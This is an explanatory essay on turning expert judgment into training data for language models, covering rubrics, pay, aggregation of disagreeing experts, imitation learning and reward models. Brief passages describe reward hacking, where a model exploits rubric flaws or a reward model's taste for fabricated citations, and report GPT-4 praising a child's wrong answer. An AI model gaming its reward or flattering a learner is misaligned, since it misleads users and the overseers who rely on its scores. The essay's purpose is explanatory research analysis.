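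- **The intention.** The teacher might want to diagnose the mistake, hint at it, correct it or just keep the child motivated.

The researchers revised the menus until the teachers found them natural to use, and then two other teachers used them successfully. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later trial of a tutoring assistant built on this work, calls the method think-aloud, although the teachers explained their replies afterwards.

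Next, teachers labelled 700 exchanges with the three decisions and wrote two replies of their own for each exchange. Training took a couple of meetings and 20 practice items, after which each item took 2 to 10 minutes. At that rate, 1,400 replies take about 47 to 233 hours and cost roughly $1,900 to $9,300 at the teachers' pay of $40 an hour.

In one exchange, a child said that 15 − 6 is 11. The tutor replied, "That was a good effort." The expert teacher counted down six numbers from 15 with the child to reach 9. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, congratulated the child as if 11 were correct. When the researchers gave it the teacher's three decisions, GPT-4 split 15 into 10 and 5 and reached 9.

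Other teachers, who didn't know who or what had written each reply, then compared the replies with the original tutor's on a scale from −2 to 2. When asked which reply they would rather use, they gave the expert teachers' own replies an average score of 1.26.

| Source of the three decisions | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the model just replied | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Expert teachers | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
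| The model itself, using the menus | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Random choice from the menus | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 did about as well when it chose from the menus itself as when it used the teachers' choices. Most of its improvement therefore seems to have come from the menus, which grew out of several months of collaboration with teachers, rather than from anyone labelling each exchange. But the menus helped only when the choices were sensible. Random choices made the replies worse than no guidance, and GPT-3.5 did worse when it chose for itself.

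Each score comes from only 40 replies, with three raters for each, and no child saw the replies. The researchers put the decisions into the models' instructions and didn't train these models on the teachers' replies, so the result is more about guiding a model with expert knowledge than about imitation. Some of the transcripts lacked the maths problem itself, which had been on a shared whiteboard. Records often leave out something that the people involved could see, and the expert has to judge without it.

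### Rubrics

A rubric lets a model apply an expert's standards repeatedly without the expert present. The best-known example in medicine is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations. A newer set, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes it in a larger collection of medical tests, reports scores adjusted for answer length because length can affect an automatic grader's scores.

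Each criterion in a rubric carries points, which are negative for things an answer shouldn't do. Suppose a rubric gives 8 points for telling the patient to go to hospital, 5 for asking about other medicines and −6 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that tells the patient to go to hospital but also recommends the dose gets 8 − 6 = 2 points out of a possible 13, or 15%.

Writing good criteria is harder. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 lawyers and finance professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer and contain everything a grader needs to know. The writers chose one of six levels for how important or harmful the point was before giving it a numerical weight, which makes the weights less arbitrary. A second expert reviewed and edited their work.

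Independent experts accepted 93.9% of the finished criteria as valid. But when two experts used the criteria to grade the same answers, their kappa was only 0.59. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement chance would produce.) Experts evidently agree more easily on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contains it.

Physicians had the same trouble with HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 gradings by 186 physicians and found that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. Chance could account for much of their agreement, since they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree only about 35% of the time.

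Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points, so a few harsh graders did not cause it. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. It therefore makes sense to fill in missing facts before asking more physicians, but most of the disagreement will remain, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation and most of the rest was specific to the individual case.

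In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, physicians often disagreed about plausible answers that left something implicit, such as the follow-up plan or when a patient needs emergency care. A criterion can prevent some of these disagreements by stating whether an answer must make such details explicit.

Developers now also use rubrics for training. A second model checks each answer against the criteria, and the weighted total becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained never sees an expert's answer, so it is no longer imitating one. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small example that used 402 prompts, with about seven expert-checked criteria for each. The model's score on prompts kept out of training rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the grading cost about $12. That gain is somewhat inflated because the reported checkpoint was the best of ten on those same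 prompts. The score on the training prompts rose through the third pass and then fell.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which covers medicine and science, found that a fixed list of criteria for every question worked less well as a training reward than a list written for each one, because the fixed list missed what particular questions required. An omission that hardly matters when grading a hundred answers may also matter a lot after thousands of rounds of training, because the model can learn to exploit flaws in the list without improving its answers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses this problem, which is called reward hacking.

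### The price of expert-written data

Expert-written task sets tend to be small. *ProfBench* (2025), which has 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, attributes this to the time each task takes and the difficulty of recruiting experts such as physics PhDs with industry experience.

*LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of a set of Chinese legal questions in unusual detail. Three legal experts worked on each of 872 questions, and each expert received between $44.10 and $73.50 per question, for a total of about $154,000. The finished set has 649 questions, so each one cost about $237.

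The team dropped some questions after a quality check. Large, medium and small versions of the same language model answered every question, and if the rubric didn't rank their answers by model size, the team tried to fix the rubric or discarded the question. This catches vague criteria with little effort, but it assumes that the larger model gives the better answer, which won't always be true.

Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, instead tested each rubric against the judgment of the clinician who wrote it. Their software uses audio of medical appointments to draft entries for the patient's record. A clinician picked the best and worst of three to five drafts and then wrote a rubric. A model used the rubric to grade each of the two drafts three times, and the rubric passed only if the best draft's lowest score was above the worst draft's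 highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The clinicians found some things, including the patient's emotions, hard to put into criteria.

Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics, or 17.7 minutes for each accepted one. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric would cost $29.50, while a language model wrote rubrics for $0.02 each.

It is less clear whether the model's cheap rubrics are good enough. The team used the rubrics to rank ten drafts per appointment from each of seven versions of the software. For the first four versions, rankings from two clinicians' rubrics agreed more closely (a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.57) than rankings from a clinician's and the model's (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three, agreement between clinician and model was as high or slightly higher, at 0.42 to 0.46 against 0.38 to 0.43 between clinicians. But by then most of the drafts were good, which left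 few differences to rank. The study also concerned the accuracy of notes, not medical decisions, and the company that makes the software paid for it.

In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports a blind comparison in which three in-house analysts mostly preferred generated rubrics to expert-written ones on 45 questions. It seems sensible to let a model draft routine criteria and save the experts' time for correcting them. For some cases, though, experts should write from scratch, because a draft may steer them towards what it already contains.

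### Whom to ask, and about how many cases

Armstrong recommends studying at least five experts and perhaps ten, or more if they differ a lot. For each expert, he suggests at least 20 constructed cases or more than 100 real ones, where the cues overlap and contain measurement errors. He calls these case numbers rough estimates, based on existing studies and conversations with a few researchers. They are consistent with Goldberg's results, in which models of clinicians stopped improving somewhere past 100 cases.

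These figures are for regressions with a handful of cues. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about most subjects, so teaching it how experts approach a case may take fewer examples, as with the maths teachers. But free text has no fixed list of cues, and a hundred cases can easily miss a whole type of problem. A reasonable way to start is to discuss a few dozen varied cases in depth with five to ten experts, test the model on new ones, and collect more of the kinds it gets wrong.

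Testing a model now probably takes more cases than teaching it does. If a model gets 80% of 100 test cases right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 400 cases, it is still about 4 points.

Armstrong advises asking the people with the best record at the task. People who find out how their forecasts turned out are especially useful. He cites research showing that experienced weather forecasters, who get good feedback, use a wider set of cues than novices. He also recommends experts who see different sides of a problem. To forecast the sales of a planned shop, one might ask a market researcher, a store manager, an estate agent and a local retailer.

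Credentials are easier to check than records of success. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, required contributors to have at least three years of practice, had senior colleagues review their trial work, and dropped those whose work was inconsistent in quality. Dropping people because they disagree with the others is different and could make a model less accurate, since it can only cancel out mistakes that differ between experts.

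### Choosing cases that teach the most

Labeling easy cases mostly wastes an expert's time. Active learning instead selects the case whose label would most improve the model, usually one where its prediction is uncertain. Suppose doctors treat everyone above a certain blood pressure and the model has to find the cut-off. Asking about the middle of the remaining range halves it every time, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. With random cases, the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to their number. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* gives the same two rates and notes that retraining a large model after every answer takes a lot of computation. The usual remedy is to choose cases in batches.

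Google applied this to checking advertisements for harmful content. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how a language model first labelled a large pool of examples. Software then grouped similar examples and looked for places where the harmful and harmless labels overlapped. Experts reviewed only the examples from these overlaps, the model trained on their answers, and the cycle began again. The technology site Kocpc reports that fewer than 500 expert labels replaced about 100,000, and that a smaller model performed equally well while a larger one improved. About 95% of the ads were harmless, so a random 500 would have included only about 25 harmful ones.

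However, cases near the boundary are also the ones experts disagree about. In HealthBench, physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Borderline cases therefore need more than one expert. Keeping a random sample for testing is also useful, because a model's score on hard cases doesn't show how well it will do on the usual mix of cases.

### Consent and pay

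Wang and colleagues paid the teachers who developed the menus $50 an hour and those who labelled exchanges $40. Chen and colleagues paid per item, and paid more for difficult questions. Adjusting pay for difficulty is important because a hard exchange took the maths teachers up to five times as long as an easy one, and a flat fee per item rewards people for rushing the cases that matter most.

Consent is simplest when experts produce new material for the project. With records of past work, researchers can easily agree terms with the organisation that holds them and forget to seek consent from the people who wrote them. For the tutoring transcripts, the researchers signed agreements with the tutoring company and the school district, and the company removed the names of children and tutors.

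Before they start, experts should know whether the model will imitate them individually or as part of a group, whether anyone will sell its advice, whether their names will appear, and what happens if they later withdraw. Deleting an expert's answers from a file is easy, but removing their influence from a model already trained on those answers usually means retraining it. A few days of an expert's work may shape the model's advice for years, so she may reasonably ask for more than her usual hourly rate.

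## Combining experts who disagree

Experts who judge the same case often give different answers, and anyone training a model on those answers has to decide what to do about it. The simplest rule is the majority vote. Suppose five experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

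If eleven experts each have an independent 70% chance of being right, their majority is right 92% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that this figure approaches 100% as the group grows, but only if each voter is right more than half the time. Five experts who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 32% of the time. With many possible answers, the threshold is lower, because the wrong votes may be split among them. Sampling a language model at a low temperature is similar to taking a majority vote among the people who wrote its training text, so the same arithmetic applies.

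### What correlation does

Experts' mistakes are rarely independent. Two cardiologists may have had the same teacher, and they probably read the same journals. Suppose that each expert's estimate of some number has an error with variance *s*², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* experts then has an error with variance

ρ*s*² + (1 − ρ)*s*²/*n*

Adding experts shrinks only the second term. The first behaves like a shared error, except that it is too high on some questions and too low on others. Averaging *k* independent experts would give a variance of *s*²/*k*, and setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the panel is worth:

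*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 10/3.7 = 2.7 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1/0.3 = 3.3. Four experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth 3.1, so a small panel from different hospitals can be better than a large one from a single department. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be remarkably low. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, recommended either training experts to keep their opinions fairly independent or allowing for the dependence when combining those opinions.

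The arithmetic is slightly different for votes. Suppose five experts are each right 70% of the time. On 30% of cases they all repeat the same textbook answer, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the rest they judge independently. Their correlation is then 0.3, and the majority is right 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 83.7% = 79.6% of the time. Even with a thousand experts, the majority could not be right more than 91% of the time, because the shared textbook answer would still be wrong on 9% of all cases.

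Real panels show correlations at least this high. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, recorded whether each expert's best estimate was above or below the true value. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight specialists on how radioactive material disperses and 0.32 among five investment managers forecasting office rents. If the formula applies, the eight specialists were equivalent to 1.6 independent experts and the five managers to 2.2. A statistical test rejected independence in about half of the panels, mostly those with many questions, so the other panels may have had too little data to detect dependence. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, looked at 40 larger panels with 698 experts and found an average correlation of 0.39, which would put the ceiling at about 2.6 independent experts.

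Building the correlation into the combined forecast doesn't necessarily help. When Kallen and Cooke tried a method that does this on the radioactivity panel, the forecast was much more confident but much less reliable than a plain average.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless expert as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to tell them apart when nobody knows the right answers. Their method estimates a table of error rates for each expert, such as how often she says "mild" when the truth is "severe". It usually takes the majority vote as a first guess at the right answers and then alternates between two steps:

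1. Treat the current answers as correct, and work out each expert's error rates and how common each answer is.
2. Treat those error rates as correct, and recompute how probable each answer is for every case.

The computer repeats the steps until the numbers barely change. In the second step, it multiplies how common answer *k* is by each expert's chance of saying what she said if *k* were true. The probability of *k* is proportional to this product.

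Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Doctor A is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has it, while B and C are each right 60% of the time. A says the patient is ill and the other two say he is healthy. The odds that he is ill are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1, so the method labels him ill, against the majority. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips of people who are bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, used this method to combine several people's ratings of each clip into one label.

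The method estimates each expert's reliability from their agreement with the others, so it can't detect an error that most of them share. If four out of five experts follow the same bad rule, it will rate the fifth as incompetent. For the same reason, it would have rated the 1917 corn judges as highly reliable. As *SURF* (2020) explains, the method also assumes that experts answer independently and that their errors depend on the true label but not on the particular case. Both assumptions fail when, for example, every radiologist misses the same fracture because it is faint.

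The result can also depend on the starting point, because the procedure finds only a local maximum, a solution better than any nearby one (*Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection*, 2022). A few cases with trusted answers help with this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two automatic labellers to reconcile, and started the procedure from 400 labels that people had checked. For ratings on a continuous scale, such as essay quality, a different method may be better, since *AGORA* (2026) shows that sorting quality into separate classes causes some error that more data can't remove.

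### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke took a different approach, which he calls the classical model. Before answering the real questions, experts answer test questions from their own field, usually about ten or more. The analyst already knows the answers to these or will soon learn them. For each quantity, experts give a low figure that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that they think it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

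These figures divide the possible values into four intervals, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures whether they do. In the notation of Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the analyst computes

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the share of true values that interval *k* should catch, and sₖ is the share that it did catch. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 in the four intervals, the score is about 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, because the expert was far too sure of herself, it is about 0.00014.

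An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so there is also an information score, which measures how concentrated her estimates are:

I = average over questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the question's range that interval *k* covers. The range extends a little beyond the lowest and highest figures anyone gave, and beyond the true answer. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over this range scores 0.

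Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but she gets no weight if her calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. Calibration largely determines the weights because it can vary ten-thousandfold within a panel of five, while information varies much less. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that about three quarters of 530 experts selected for professional studies because of their expertise failed a calibration test at the usual 5% level.

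The weights apply to the experts' whole probability distributions, not to their best guesses. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives a range from 5 to 6, which neither believes. Mixing the distributions keeps both possibilities. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella; the answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the median of the mixed distribution was close to 200, even with equal weights. Across 49 studies, the error from averaging the middle estimates was typically 1.46 times the error from using the median of an equally weighted mixture, and 1.65 times the error from using the median of a performance-weighted one.

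### The dispute over equal weights

Researchers have long disputed whether performance weights are worth the trouble. Cooke is a party to the dispute, having also co-written the two main studies in their favour. Analysts seldom learn the answers to the real questions, so these studies set the weights on 80% of the test questions, scored the forecasts on the rest, and averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the questions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later raised the count to 42 of 49. The performance-weighted forecasts had a somewhat lower calibration score, 0.43 against 0.54, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 0.5. They did better overall because they were more informative. In the earlier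 study, their information score was about double that of the equally weighted forecasts, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

Those results use Cooke's own score as the yardstick. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this may favour his method, and that early comparisons even tested the weights on the questions that had set them. The newer studies fix the second problem. On the first, Colson and Cooke point to a study by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the weighted forecast's median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million trial predictions. (These came from repeatedly dividing up the questions of 62 studies, so there was far less independent evidence than the number suggests.)

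An earlier test by Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. He left out one question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights, and give the example of a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%, so they deserve equal weight. Leaving out one of the tails makes the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1. The combined forecast for the omitted toss then gives tails a 32% chance instead of 50%, although that toss was a tail.

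The weights can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, eight experts received weight under at least one choice of training questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the choice. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the winning combination gave all the weight to the single best expert. Calleo adds that test questions are often about the same thing in different regions or years, so one surprise can count against an expert many times. In three social-science studies, the 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

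Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that one such critique, by Bolger and Rowe, had not used the public data on how experts perform. But equal weights hold up well outside Cooke's studies. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which concerns surveys of inflation forecasters, describes equal weights as hard to beat in practice. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), performance weights made a human panel's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths better or worse depending on how the researchers filled in forecasts that people had skipped.

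How much unequal weights help probably depends on how different the experts are. Cooke and colleagues reshuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times to see what luck alone would produce. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the reshuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. They also estimate that about a fifth of panels may have no lasting differences between members, and unequal weights can only add noise to such a panel. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models and found that equal weights did well until unreliable members joined. It seems reasonable to start with equal weights and use test questions mainly to find the experts who should have little or no weight.

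### A model of each doctor

Dawid and Skene's method and Cooke's both combine the experts before training a model. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained the model first and combined the experts afterwards. Ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded 126,522 photographs of the retina from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease, but most of the doctors had graded only a small fraction of the images. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw an image again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time.

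The researchers built one neural network with 31 outputs. Thirty of them each predicted the grade that a particular doctor would give, and the last represented all the doctors who had graded fewer than 1,000 images. The researchers trained each output only on images that its doctor or doctors had graded. For a new image, the network averaged all 31 predictions.

In a second stage, the researchers froze these predictions and learned a weight for each modelled doctor. They adjusted the weights so that, for each training image, the weighted average of the predicted opinions of doctors who had not graded it came as close as possible to the grades from those who had. This needs no answer key. It also gives more weight to a doctor whose mistakes differ from everyone else's, because that doctor's opinion improves the average more.

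| What the network learned from | Wrong grade, out of five | Wrong on whether disease was at least moderate |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors' average opinion | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Labels adjusted for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| Each doctor separately, then a plain average | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| Each doctor separately, then learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |

The adjusted labels, which came from a method derived from Dawid and Skene's, improved results by only 0.09 percentage points. Modelling each doctor separately gained 1.97 points before any weighting, and weighting added another 1.28. Letting the weights vary from image to image brought no further gain, perhaps because the doctors' strengths were too similar.

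A simpler choice, whether to train on all five grades, mattered even more for the yes-or-no question in the last column. When the network learned only whether the disease was at least moderate, it was wrong 11.27% of the time. Learning all five grades from the average opinion reduced this to 9.92%, so it is better not to simplify labels before training.

All these figures were calculated against the consensus of three retina specialists, who discussed every disagreement and whose own grades were not in the training data. They therefore show that the network came closer to the judgment of a better panel, but they don't measure how well it predicts who will lose their sight. The method also needs each expert to grade many cases, about 1,000 in this study.

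Experts' errors can cancel even when the experts judge different cases. Guan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits after changing 80% of the labels to random wrong digits. It misread only 8.23% of new digits, because it could average over many similar pictures. Learning this way takes many more labels, though: 60,000 labels with this error rate were only about as useful as 1,000 correct ones.

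### When to keep the disagreement

Some disagreement is noise, which is best averaged out. But the ophthalmologists agreed with themselves 70.7% of the time and with each other only 55.4% of the time. If they had differed only because each was inconsistent, the two rates would have been about the same. The gap suggests lasting differences between them, which could be in skill but also in strictness or training.

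Sometimes experts disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the question. If six doctors out of ten diagnose one disease and four diagnose another, training on a single label teaches the model to be certain when the doctors as a group were not. The same split can arise because each doctor is about 60% sure of the first disease, or because six are certain of it and four are certain of the other. A patient would want to know which is the case, and only the doctors' stated probabilities can show it.

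Experts may also agree on the facts but want different things. One surgeon would operate on a frail 90-year-old to give her the best chance of living longer, while another would not operate, to protect her remaining independence. No test question can establish which surgeon deserves more weight. A useful label would record both options and the reason for each, so the patient can choose.

Schools of practice raise a different problem, because each school's method may work only as a whole. If one hospital starts with a low dose and raises it weekly, while another starts high and tapers off, the average is a constant dose that neither would give. Voting on the parts of a judgment can also go wrong. Suppose a treatment is suitable only if three conditions all hold. Of five experts, the first doubts only condition one, the second only condition two and the third only condition three, while the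 other two accept everything. Each condition passes by four votes to one, yet three of the five experts would refuse the treatment. It is safer to record each expert's judgment whole and note the school it comes from. A model trained on such records could then produce the judgment of whichever school the user chooses.

To report how opinion is spread, a model has to learn the spread, so its training target for each case can be the share of experts behind each answer rather than only the most common answer. Sampling at a low temperature would hide the spread, so the user needs to see the probabilities or a tally of many answers sampled at a temperature of 1. An adviser could say that most specialists would start drug X now, but about a quarter prefer Y for patients with kidney trouble. For numerical estimates, it can show the mixed distribution, with two peaks if the experts fall into two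 camps. Whoever runs the model should check the reported spread against a fresh group of experts, because the model can be wrong about how much experts disagree.

### When the minority is right

Suppose two doctors out of ten think a mole is cancerous, and missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the doctors' split is even a rough guide to the probability, the patient should have a biopsy. But a majority vote would label the mole "benign", and a model trained on labels like this would learn to send such patients home.

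Agreement among experts is a poor guide to whether the majority is right. In the 40 panels Cooke studied, it didn't predict how well a panel did. When a panel was well calibrated overall, the better-calibrated experts tended to be those whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges. In poorly calibrated panels, the better experts tended to be those whose pattern of hits and misses differed from the rest. You need some questions with known answers to tell which kind of panel you have.

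Dissenters may also be the first to notice something, such as a new side effect, that the other experts will accept a few years later. If the data set contains only the majority label, nobody can later check who was right. Storing each expert's answer and reasons, under a code instead of a name if necessary, costs very little and lets researchers recompute the labels once outcomes are known.

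## Choosing between expert answers, expert ratings and outcomes as training data

After a team has collected and combined its experts' judgments, it has to decide how a model will learn from them. The cheapest option is to put them in a general model's instructions without training it. The other options are fine-tuning on experts' answers, reinforcement learning on experts' ratings or rubrics, and reinforcement learning on real outcomes.

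| Route | What it needs | What limits its accuracy | How it tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Expert guidance or worked cases that fit in the instructions | What the model already understands | It falls back on what it knew before, or follows bad guidance |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Full expert answers to many cases | The experts' knowledge | It copies shared errors, and in long tasks its own mistakes pile up |
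| Reinforcement learning on ratings | Ratings, and an automatic judge that can score thousands of attempts | How well the experts recognise a good answer | It finds bad answers that the judge likes |
| Reinforcement learning on outcomes | Results that arrive quickly and in large numbers | How closely the measured result matches the real goal | It improves the measure and not the thing measured |

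### Prompting

GPT-4 wrote better replies to children's maths mistakes, without retraining, when its instructions included the experienced teachers' menus. Updating the advice later only means editing a document, so putting expert advice in the instructions is the obvious thing to try first.

People disagree about how much a model can learn this way. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that language models are good with concepts they met in training and bad with new ones they have met only in the prompt. He imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a linear algebra textbook to consult. Nobody has run this experiment, but he predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the book. The book's ideas build on one another, and because the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would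 stay the same, it would have to work out all those ideas again for every word it wrote. One commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations that made the later steps easier.

This may not matter for most expert advice. A model trained on many medical texts already has the concepts, and only has to learn which ones a particular clinic's experts apply and when. This is a bigger concern for a factory with unusual machines and procedures that nobody has written about.

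### Copying answers

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that a model trained to copy an expert is generally not meant to outperform that expert. The exceptions come from cancelling out noise and combining specialisms. Imitation is attractive because training is quick, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands or millions of trial-and-error steps.

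In a task of many steps, one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a model adjusts a patient's insulin over *T* visits, and at each visit has a chance *e* of doing something the expert wouldn't. After the first mistake, the patient may be in a state that never came up in the expert's records, and the model may get every later step wrong as well. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the arithmetic. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting that one. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

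Σ e(1 − e)^(t−1) · (T − t + 1) ≤ e·T(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of *T*. If the model could recover at once from each mistake, the expected number would be only e·T. With a 1% chance of error per step, a model that never recovers gets about 2 steps wrong out of 20 and about 7 out of 40. One that always recovers gets 0.2 and 0.4 wrong.

The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011. The model attempts the task, with the expert taking some of the turns. The expert records what she would do in every situation that comes up. The model then trains on all the records so far and tries again, with the expert taking fewer turns each time. Her answers then cover the situations that the model's mistakes lead to.

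How much this helps depends on the task. According to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), the worst-case performance loss falls from the order of e·T² to e·μT, where μ is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If some mistakes are impossible to undo, μ can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) derives a guarantee for a version of DAgger, but in many settings it is weaker than the guarantee for plain copying with the standard text-prediction objective. The loss from plain copying may therefore grow with T², but only a trial will show whether it does.

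Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, ran such a trial on fixing bugs in real software, where an early mistake can derail every later step. Their two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the test problems after training with DAgger, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the next-best method, in which the small model took every turn and the teacher corrected it.

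The teacher was a larger language model, though, and it could answer at every step of thousands of attempts, which a scarce human expert can't do. Letting the model handle the first part of a case and having the expert take over from there is probably more practical. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach, which beat both plain fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on outcomes, and roughly matched the runner-up. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) develops a related method, also for software.

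### Searching a model of expert taste

Ratings capture some of the tacit knowledge that experts can't put into their own answers. In Cunningham's simple model, a person's real judgment of a text is a weighted sum of its features, but she can state only a rough version of the weights. If she writes by her stated rule, she won't produce the text she would like best. A computer with enough of her ratings can learn the real weights, score a huge number of texts, and keep the one with the highest predicted rating.

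He cites an experiment in which a model trained on ratings of summaries, then wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He also points out a weakness in the experiment, that the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

A program that predicts ratings is called a reward model. Two common methods use it to find highly rated answers. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and returns the one with the highest predicted rating, while reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers so that it produces highly rated ones. Either method can make answers worse if it optimizes the predicted rating too strongly. Suppose that one candidate answer in 1,000 cites an impressive study that doesn't exist, and that the reward model rates such answers above all others. Best-of-*n* sampling will return one of them only 1% of the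 time with 10 candidates, but 63% of the time with 1,000 and more than 99% of the time with 5,000. A wider search finds better answers up to a point, but beyond that it mostly returns answers with fake citations.

Some of these mistakes are the reward model's own, and more ratings will correct them, but others come from the experts. If doctors give high marks to long and confident answers, more of their ratings will only train the reward model to do the same more reliably.

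In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, which researchers call over-optimisation. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could always check the true score. They then trained other reward models on its preferences and optimised against those. The true score rose at first and later fell. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this happens with both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning.

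Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of rating data affects the result. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, *M* is the number of comparisons raters have made, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. *K* is the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the starting model. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once *K* passes roughly ln(pM), further optimisation can't be relied on to help and may do harm.

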